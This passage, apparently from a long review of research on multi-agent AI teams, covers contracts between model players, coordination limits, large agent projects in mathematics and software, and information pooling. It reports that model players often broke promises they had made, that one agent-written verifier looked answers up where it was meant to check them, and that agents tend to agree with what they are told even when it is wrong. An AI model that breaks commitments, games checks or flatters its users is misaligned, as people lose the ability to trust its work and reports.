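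Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and a sufficiently detailed reputation system can all support full cooperation. The theory did not predict how much these arrangements would differ in practice. Giving models more detail about reputations seemed to make them cooperate slightly less.

The wording of a contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of instances of the same model cross a board of coloured squares. Each move required a chip of the right colour, and on many boards at least one player needed chips from the other. Players could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but on average they failed to do so 32% of the time. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Some of these players may have run out of chips.

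When the players could negotiate contracts that software enforced automatically, their average joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted during the game, sometimes left players worse off than having no contract. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with a software contract and only 46% with an ordinary-language one. Players with ordinary-language contracts made fewer further trades, often on the grounds that the contract already covered what they needed, though it usually didn't.

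These were mostly small or older models, and current ones might avoid that mistake. But both contract experiments relied on software that the players could not override. People can bind themselves similarly, for example by leaving money with a third party until both sides have done their part. Neither experiment tested people in the same games. AI agents may still negotiate more cheaply. Wyse and colleagues cite economists who speculate that agents could make negotiation cheap enough for people to use tailored contracts in matters too small to justify a lawyer today. That would help wherever someone can enforce the contract. Two AIs running the armies of rival states would still have Fearon's problem unless they could merge or read each other's intentions, and nobody has yet shown that neural networks can do either reliably.

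## When does adding more AI agents to a task help?

Agents that share a goal, or that can hold each other to agreements, still have to divide the work and keep track of what the others are doing. Both take more effort as the team grows, whether its members are people or AI systems.

### Why ten workers are not ten times as fast

A team of n members has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Ten members make 45 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

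Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. This is known as Brooks's law. People who already know the project have to stop working to teach the newcomers, and each newcomer increases the number of pairs of people who must keep each other informed.

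Some work can't be divided at all. A cake that needs an hour in the oven needs an hour however many cooks there are. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit. If a share p of a job can be split among n workers, then at best

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a job takes one worker ten hours, and nine of those hours can be split among several workers. Ten workers finish that part in 54 minutes, but the other hour of work still takes an hour, so the whole job is done 5.3 times as fast. With a thousand workers, the part that can be split takes about half a minute, and the job is done 9.9 times as fast. No team can make it 10 times as fast. These figures are upper limits, because they assume that workers never wait for each other or undo each other's work.

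### AI teams as networks of computers

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, *PNAS*, November 2026) argues that the theory engineers developed for getting many computers to work on one job also applies to teams of language models. It makes two main predictions. The first is that speed-ups should follow Amdahl's law, so the share of the work that must be done in sequence limits how much faster a team can be. The second is that a team with a central plan should avoid conflicts but suffer when one member is slow, while a team that organises itself should cope better with a slow member but have more conflicts.

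The researchers gave programming tasks to teams of one to five copies of the same model, using models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Depending on the task, agents could do between 20% and 90% of the work in parallel. Amdahl's law limits five agents to a speed-up of 1.2 times on the least parallel tasks and 3.6 times on the most parallel.

In the first experiment, each agent received its assignments in advance. More divisible tasks generally sped up more, as predicted, though the results depended on the model. Even on the most divisible tasks, Mieczkowski and colleagues measured speed-ups significantly below Amdahl's limit. The median speed-up over all runs was 1.36.

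In the second experiment, the agents chose their own tasks, and the median speedup fell to 0.88, meaning the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Two agents would edit the same file at once and silently overwrite each other's changes, or one would start on a function before a teammate had written the code it relied on. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with 4 for teams with assigned tasks. Self-organised teams also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without finishing anything.

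Teams without fixed assignments coped better with slow members, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. Their slowest agent in a round typically finished 1.4 seconds behind the average, compared with 2.6 seconds in the teams with fixed assignments.

Gaining speed also took more tokens. On the least divisible tasks, teams with assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent but were only 1.13 times as fast. In self-organised teams, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

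These results may overstate how well central planning works, since the researchers specified in advance which steps depended on which. In open-ended work, someone has to discover those dependencies along the way. Still, Anthropic has noticed a similar difference in its own experiments. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy.

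Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested larger teams. Teams of one to 32 agents, all running on a version of Kimi K2, built eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. As teams grew, token use per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose again, while total token use rose throughout.

Wu and colleagues treat eight agents as the most efficient team size based on tokens per agent, which is a strange measure of efficiency. If one agent needs 100,000 tokens to build the shop and eight agents need 60,000 each, the team has used almost five times as many tokens to build the same shop. That would be worthwhile only if the team built it faster or better, and the experiment on team size measured only tokens. The rise in tokens per agent beyond eight agents is more informative, since it suggests that coordination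 was taking up a growing part of each agent's work.

Brooks's remedy was to organise programmers like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one lead. Wu and colleagues tried an AI version, in which specialists communicate mostly through a coordinator. This needs about one communication link per agent instead of one per pair of agents. It did roughly as well as existing ways of organising agents and used a similar number of tokens, but took longer, probably in part because so much has to pass through the coordinator.

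### One budget, several agents

A team that saves little time could still do better work. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) by giving a team the same total amount of computation as a single agent, so each member had less. This first version of the study covered 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. The published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covers 260.

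The nine models were GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it, three Gemini models up to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. All are well behind today's leading models. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers without checking them. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and reviewed it. In the third, every agent discussed the task with every other agent. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents.

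| Task | Worst team compared with one agent | Best team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing bugs in real software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 35% on average, and a team with a coordinator scored 63%. This work is easy to divide, since one agent can study a company's sales while another studies its debts.

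The Minecraft tasks require an agent to craft an object through a series of moves, each depending on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent was needed, and the other two used up part of the budget. The success rate fell from 57% for one agent to 28% for a team with a coordinator and 17% for independent agents.

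Kim and colleagues estimated that teams of independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on records of the runs, not how many more answers were wrong. The teams failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. On both measures, teams whose members checked each other's work contained errors better, while in a team of independent agents a mistake goes straight into the final answer.

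The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, adding others usually made results worse. In a check on the two software benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted whether adding agents would help for 94% of the combinations. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical rule, not a universal law, which seems right because their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. The Minecraft tasks were highly sequential, and a single agent's success rate on them was also above the threshold, so we can't tell from the average score which factor made teams do worse.

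### Passing on a breakthrough

A different experiment gave each agent in a team as large a budget as an agent working alone. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) used ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, goal and controls by trial and error. Each game has six to ten levels.

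The agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finishes fewer than 1% of these games on its own. They had no assigned roles and no leader, but they shared a folder where they logged discoveries and failures. Each had to claim an approach that no other agent had taken, and was supposed to adopt a teammate's approach only after seeing a clearly better result.

| Number of agents | Games solved by at least one independent agent | Games solved by a communicating team | Independent agents needed to match the team |
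|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team therefore did as well as a group of independent agents at least four times its size. The gain came from a few games, since there were only four of the 25 that a team of five ever finished. In one of those four, 65% of teams succeeded, but none of 64 lone agents did. On seven games, teams made less progress on average than the best of five independent agents, but the gap was always less than one level.

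The teams also used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents. The extra tokens don't explain the result, because the 13 or 33 independent agents needed to match a team used about four to five times as many tokens as the team.

A lone agent also failed to catch up when it could work for longer. On two of the games, Park and colleagues gave it five times the usual number of moves, the same total as a team of five, and it finished neither. This counts against the suggestion in the guide to Bostrom's book that one mind with more time could replace a group by trying varied approaches in turn. A lone model may keep returning to its first idea.

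Park and colleagues explain the teams' advantage with a simple model. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and each takes an agent an hour on average, but the time varies widely with luck. One agent needs about ten hours. If five agents work independently, the fastest takes about 6.6 hours, because it has to be fairly lucky over all ten steps. If the agents share each step as soon as one of them completes it, only one agent has to be lucky at each step, and the team finishes in two hours on average. The model assumes that sharing a step takes no time and that the agents keep searching in different ways afterwards.

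Something like this happened when three agents wrote a program to pack irregular tiles into a small rectangle. One agent suggested placing each tile where it would touch as many others as possible, but its version was slow and hardly improved the score. A second agent implemented the idea from the description alone and made it fast enough to be useful. A third extended it to count contact with the walls. The final program scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 lone agents and 0.894 for the best previously published result.

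In a third task, four copies of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. They got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best human solution known to the researchers.

Independent agents did better when time was short. In the games, they led until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, and in the digit task they led for about the first hour. When Park and colleagues gave each team member a fifth as many moves, so that the whole team had the same number as a single agent, the team did worse than the single agent on both games tested.

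Communication also didn't help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 practical computing tasks. A single attempt succeeded 52.5% of the time. At least one of two independent attempts succeeded on 62.4% of tasks, while a team of two communicating agents solved 60.7%. The official grader runs only at the end, so the agents often couldn't tell whether a partial solution was worth building on. In the model, this is like a task with only one step, where sharing progress brings no benefit.

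The gap is small and comes from only a few trials. The comparison also favours the independent agents, because they count as successful if either answer is right. A user with no grader would have to guess which answer to use.

### The same agents, better organised

When agents share ideas, they risk all following the first promising one. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, call this getting stuck in an "idea basin". The researchers, at Stanford and Northeastern universities, borrowed remedies from the study of human organisations and tested them on 23 very hard research-level mathematics problems, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

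Independent agents solved 35% of the 23 problems, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organisation solved 78%. The phased organisation first explored alternative lines of reasoning and then had a team check each promising answer, so the agents didn't have to agree on an approach before they had looked at several. The exact percentages are uncertain because each improvement amounts to only about five extra solutions. The model was the same in all three cases, so the differences must come from how the researchers used it.

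In another test, Lattimer and colleagues arranged the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. Which arrangement worked better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 percentage points.

Good organisation can sometimes make up for weaker agents. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes groups of agents that have no assigned roles, bid for work and earn rewards for useful contributions. In several tasks, groups of less able agents beat a more powerful AI system working alone.

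If there is no way to check the answer, adding agents may only make a group more predictable. NERDS (2026), a research group in Copenhagen, describes a study in which randomly paired copies of a model each picked a word and earned a reward if they matched. As the population grew, it became almost certain to settle on one particular word, sometimes the one its members individually disliked. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

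### Why the results seem to conflict

Kim and colleagues found that teams did badly at tasks with many dependent steps, but Park's teams did well at a ten-level game, which also has many dependent steps. Much of the difference comes from the budget. Kim's teams had to share one agent's budget, whereas each of Park's agents had a full one. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's budget among five, their teams also lost to a single agent. So a team can help with a sequential problem if its members have enough budget to explore each step separately, but splitting up the steps of a simple recipe wastes that budget.

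Teams need feedback to recognise progress. When an agent clears a level, it has proof that its method works, and its teammates can safely copy that method. A plausible argument in a policy memo comes with no such proof, so a teammate who adopts it may be giving up a better one. The largest gains in Park's experiments all came from tasks with frequent, trustworthy scores. This is a serious limitation because much of what managers and governments do has no such score.

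A team adds less to a given task when the model is stronger. GPT-6 Astra solves the ARC-AGI-3 games easily, so a team of five could hardly do better. Better tools can have the same effect. An earlier system used six specialised agents to set the best published score on those games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) replaced the six agents with one that had a short set of instructions, a memory and a place to run simulations. This agent scored 85.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 13.3% without such help.

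Teams may remain useful as models improve. GPT-6.1 Sol is far stronger than any model Kim and colleagues tested, and teams still helped it with problems it usually couldn't solve alone. The benefit seems to shift to harder problems as models get better. If so, AI teams will matter most for problems at the limit of what a single model can do, which are also the problems people would most like to use them for.

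Nobody knows how far the benefit grows as agents are added. Park's results improved faster than the number of agents, but only covered groups of up to five. *AgentFugue* (2026) connected up to eight copies of a Qwen model that were searching the web for answers to hard questions. The average agent's performance improved until there were about five agents and then levelled off, although the group's combined answers kept improving. Both groups were tiny compared with the roughly 10,000 agents OpenAI used for a recent result on the equations of fluid flow.

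### Which costs AI teams can avoid

AI teams largely avoid the training delay behind Brooks's law. A human newcomer may need weeks to learn a project, but an operator can copy an agent that has already read the code.

AI teams can also keep up with far more messages than human teams can. Suppose a thousand agents each post a 200-token note to a shared log every hour. The resulting 200,000 tokens fit easily in a modern context window, while a person would need more than ten hours to read them. If every agent reads every note, the team reads 200 million tokens an hour, which costs $1,600 at Fable 5.2's full input price. Doubling the team would quadruple that cost, so a very large team still needs some way to decide who reads what.

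Amdahl's law limits AI teams as much as human ones. If part of a task takes a person an hour and can't be divided, an agent that works ten times as fast finishes it in six minutes, but adding more agents won't shorten those six minutes. If the hour is spent waiting for a chemical reaction, even a faster agent doesn't help. Agents that edit the same file can overwrite each other's work just as people can, and the team may have to wait for its slowest member.

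Because copies tend to think alike, they may get stuck on one idea more often than people do. Lattimer and colleagues add that agents tend to agree with what they are told, even when it is wrong.

Unlike a manager of people, the operator of an AI team can return it to an earlier point and rerun the same project under a different structure. Human staff can't get back the time they spent on a project or forget what they learned from it. With agents, a company that wants to know whether one large group works better than three small ones can run both versions a hundred times and compare the results, provided it has a reliable way to score them.

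## What have the largest AI teams achieved, and where did they break down?

The largest AI teams so far have mostly worked on mathematics. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so agents can build on each other's results without trusting each other's judgement. Other large teams have searched software for security flaws, built games and run scientific studies. Mistakes in these kinds of work are often harder to spot.

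### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long. Mathematicians have long wanted to *formalise* the proof, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. A proof written for people skips steps that readers will find obvious, but a proof in Lean must include them.

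In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days, using about 6 billion output tokens. It contains 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Anthropic's first attempts had failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that they also duplicated work. The paper comes from DAPLab, the Columbia University group behind the Prove2Me platform, on which the agents finally succeeded. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding automatically generated text.

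Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of statements. Suppose an agent can't prove statement A directly but can show that A follows from B and C. It adds B and C to the graph, where other agents can see that they need proofs and start on them. Once both are proved, the platform marks A as proved too. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite each other's work, and Lean can check the argument for A before anyone has proved B or C. Every statement also has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find results they can reuse.

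This method wastes a lot of work if B turns out to be false, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example from the last day. One agent approved a lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one) after arguing that a certain case would work out, but another agent computed the case and found that the lemma was false. Both ran on the same model, so copies of a model can catch each other's mistakes, at least when they check in different ways.

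The agents were poor at predicting how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening. Later, one agent took just over two hours on a step that a teammate had expected to take weeks, mostly because it had already proved the hard part in another form. These errors probably did little harm, since an agent that finished early could pick another open statement from the graph. They would have mattered more if a manager had assigned all the work in advance.

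Tianyi Peng, the researcher who ran the project, occasionally told the agents what to prioritise. The only part of the new mathematics and Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. But the agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, and they adapted 106 files from two human projects.

One of those projects allows the closest comparison with human work, because Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community effort to formalise the same theorem in 2024. Mathematicians expected that effort to take years, and Georges Gonthier and his colleagues had earlier spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem. The agents were much faster, but their proof is more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and it isn't yet in a form that could be added to Mathlib. Buzzard still considers AI-written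 proofs of this kind robust enough for others to build on.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, Anthropic tried again with a much larger team and without Prove2Me. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the result.

| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
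| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| How agents shared work | Prove2Me | An ordinary database |
| Human advice during the run | Occasional | None |

A lead agent split up the problem and assigned the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. This kind of database can handle many agents writing at once, so if two helpers try to claim the same task, it can accept one claim and reject the other.

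The second team finished about nine times as fast, but it also had a newer model and a head start. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove, which were the theorem itself and 59 milestones leading to it. It also gave the team the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The first team had to work out many of these intermediate steps itself, so we can't tell how much of the speed-up came from having more agents.

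Many of the agents may have spent much of their time waiting. The 1,000 agents produced two billion tokens in 28.7 hours, or about 19 tokens a second each, while the released version of Fable 5.2 can write 103 tokens a second. The agents also had to read, and to wait for Lean to check their proofs, and some may have had nothing useful to do.

When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, hardware limits caused problems before coordination did. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. It solved this by giving each agent its own small virtual machine.

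The second run is some evidence that AI teams no longer need specially designed ways of working. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to have to organise agents carefully, much as they would build a company, but now thinks he was wrong and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do." The thousand agents did manage with a database and a simple hierarchy, but they also started with a list of milestones, and choosing good milestones is a large part of organising a project.

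### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

Both Fermat teams were formalising a proof that people had already found, but OpenAI's team of about 10,000 agents found a new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether this could happen.

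OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how people organised the work. They asked some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Agents could communicate only within their own group. A team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They later used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The proof came 88 hours after the start.

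The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. That is one message for every 48,000 tokens, or about two and a half messages in the length of a novel. So they worked mostly on their own and messaged each other only occasionally, which must have kept communication overhead down.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars". The controversy concerns two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on a closely related problem and had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before it was public, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

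### Searching for software flaws

Anthropic compared a team of communicating agents with independent agents in a search for security flaws. The team's 45 agents had identical instructions and a shared forum. They searched 15 open-source software projects and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. Each independent agent searched a part of the code that the researchers had chosen.

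With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million.

Much of this difference came from where the agents looked. The researchers had told the independent agents to search only the core code of each project, while the team could look anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core. If we count only flaws in the core, the team found about five per million tokens, which Anthropic regards as comparable to the independent agents' rate. The comparison therefore shows the value of letting agents search where flaws are easy to find, but we can't tell from it how much the forum helped, because nobody tested independent agents with the same freedom.

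The two methods found 12 of the same flaws, which is more than half of everything the independent agents found. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the overlap is small mainly because the independent agents found few flaws.

The team still seems to have gained something from working together. Its members built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and they kept finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate. Finding flaws is an easy job to share, though, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil anyone else's work.

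### Building a game together

Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, a task in which one agent's code often depends on another's. The games were bad. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling controls and were very hard to learn. It made little difference whether teams chose their own structure, had prescribed roles such as artistic direction and play testing, or had an agent as CEO.

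The larger teams had trouble combining their agents' work. Programmers on a shared project usually submit each change as a *pull request*, which becomes part of the project only when someone merges it into the main version. The share of pull requests that the agents merged fell steeply as teams grew. In the teams of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running on Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they merged few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

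Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding each other's work. The typical agent worked on files that it had written almost entirely by itself. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a large share of their changes while also working heavily on shared files, and the games they produced were still poor.

An earlier software project went much better. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. They produced 100,000 lines for $20,000, and their compiler can compile the Linux operating system. At $100 an hour, $20,000 would pay a human programmer for 200 hours, far too little time to write such a program by hand.

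The compiler team was smaller, but it also had a clearer goal. Agents can test a compiler by compiling existing programs and checking that they work. But a game can pass every technical test and still be tedious. Better coordination wouldn't fix this, since Anthropic says its models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

### Nine hundred AI scientists

In a twelve-week experiment, 35 human laboratories ran 936 AI agents as scientists. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall led the study, *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), which Maier describes in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). The laboratories chose the topics and provided the computers, but people were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models, and discussed them in chat rooms they had set up themselves.

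The agents were good at checking numbers. When they recalculated main findings from saved data, they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Only 23% of all the studies reported support for the main hypothesis, so the agents were evidently willing to report failures.

AI agents were much less reliable when they reviewed a paper without running its code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Reviewers who read only the text noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these mentioned the problem. When the agent editing the journal read the code of three submissions, it found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked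 them up instead.

The agents were also poor at interpreting results. If a drug trial with ten patients finds no clear benefit, the drug may still work, because the trial was too small to tell. Yet in 68% of the 552 summaries that reported no clear effect, the agents treated this as proof that there was none. Some agents mistook errors caused by an overloaded computer service for a scientific discovery.

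The study's evidence on new ideas comes mainly from one subject, how models can keep learning without forgetting. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies on this subject with 166 papers by humans.

| | Human papers | Agents' studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, test or problem | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the best existing one | 76% | 11% |

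This comparison probably overstates how far the agents fall behind human researchers. The human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which reject most submissions and favour new ideas, while the agents' studies had not been filtered this way. But this difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A second comparison found a much smaller gap. On a ten-point scale, two AI judges rated 202 of the agents' papers about 0.4 points lower for novelty than similar human papers, and about two points higher for rigour. But these ratings deserve little weight. The judges read only the text, and all 21 arrangements of text-only AI judges tested in the study failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled.

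Connecting 936 AI scientists also produced little cumulative progress. Chains of studies citing earlier studies did not exceed the length expected by chance. When agents could see each other's scores, they crowded around an early leader. Other groups of AI copies have shown the same conformity.

People may struggle to check all the work that AI teams produce. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave teams of agents a topic and told them to keep making useful progress. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, long drafts and formal proofs in five fields. The two researchers estimate that reviewing it all would take them months. Lean can check the formal proofs, but somebody still has to decide which are interesting.

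### Do more agents bring speed or intelligence?

The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that large teams will achieve much that smaller ones couldn't. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he argues that extra agents mainly add speed and do much less for intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as teams grow and may stop altogether, whereas forecasts in which AI rapidly improves itself assume far larger gains. He therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

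Naam also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew by only 60%. This is weaker evidence about teams, because a shortage of chips for running the experiments could produce the same gap. He acknowledges that he has less data than he would like, and that better ways of dividing problems among agents could change his conclusion.

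The Fermat results fit his argument well. A thousand agents did in little more than a day what dozens had done in 11 days, so the larger team was faster but didn't show that it could solve a harder problem. The 936 scientists also fit his argument, because they did a lot of competent work but had few new ideas. However, most of them were working on separate studies, and nobody had organised them to work together on one breakthrough.

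Navier–Stokes is the most important test because the agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It shows that Naam's breakthroughs are possible with a large team, but not that they require one. OpenAI used a model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, replaced it with a better version during the work, and didn't report how a smaller team would have done on the same problem. The related problem needed only about 100 agents, which suggests that much of the success came from the model itself.

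However, large gains in speed can make an otherwise impractical project possible. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that held up to 10,000 agents, a single agent writing at Fable 5.2's speed would need between four months and two and a half years to match what OpenAI's team did in less than four days. This assumes that a single agent would eventually succeed, and Park and colleagues' experiments with games suggest that it might not.

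Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the limits of large teams matter while models are improving so quickly. A company that gains little from adding a ten-thousandth agent can wait a few months and replace all its agents with better ones.

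## Can a group of AIs pool what each of them knows?

A group can hold every fact it needs and still make the wrong decision. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 found that several American agencies each had clues to the plot, but none put them together. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a study of AI help in human meetings, quotes the commission's view that the main obstacle was "the human or systemic resistance to sharing information". Most of the AI models that researchers have tested fail in the same way, even though AI agents can message each other instantly and have no careers to protect.

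### When the deciding facts are scattered

Psychologists study this problem with a task called a *hidden profile*, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option. Suppose four managers have to hire either Anna or Ben. Each fact they have favours one candidate, and all the facts matter equally.

| | Points all four managers know | Points only one manager knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
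| Anna | 1 | 4 (one per manager) | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Each manager knows two points for Anna and three for Ben, so each prefers Ben. Together they know five points for Anna and the same three for Ben. In a vote, they would all choose Ben, and giving more weight to confident voters wouldn't help, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* explains with a similar example about a criminal suspect. To find out that Anna has more points in her favor, the managers have to tell each other their facts.

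In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each student had just some of the facts, only 18% did, even though the researchers had warned students that others might know things they didn't. Discussion didn't help. In one version, 25% of students preferred the best candidate before discussion and 20% did afterwards.

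Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each manager has a 30% chance of mentioning any point he knows. A point that only one manager knows will come up 30% of the time, but one that all four know will come up 76% of the time, because it is left out only if all four fail to mention it. People also tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer.

Sharing all the facts does not always lead a group to the right choice. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* that almost half of groups would still fail if their members exchanged every fact. People rate information that supports their first choice more highly than information that contradicts it, so they often stick to that choice.

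A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, tasks in which the relevant facts are scattered among a group's members. It found that these groups were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which every member had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). But in that paper's own experiment, 23 of 44 groups chose correctly.

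The order of discussion can make a large difference. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 40% of groups succeeded when members exchanged facts before saying whom they preferred, compared with 7% when they started with their preferences. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a meta-analysis of 4,795 groups by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, found that structured discussion also led people to share more. But people shared less when their knowledge overlapped less, which is when sharing matters most.

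### AI groups with the same problem

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a hidden-profile test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. It ran 400 episodes per model and counted a success when most of the group voted for the better option. Mythos 5 groups succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models succeeded only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, because the facts that all four agents had favored the worse option. A single agent with all the facts was right in nearly every case.

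*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) reports a broader test with 65 tasks and 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. The groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts.

On three of the tasks, the researchers also tested people. When given all the facts, people were right 60% of the time and GPT-4.1 was right 73% of the time. When the facts were split among group members, people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and GPT-4.1 was right 23% of the time. So GPT-4.1 was better than people at judging the full set of facts but worse at pooling them.

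Li and colleagues then tried different ways of communicating on 18 of the tasks.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
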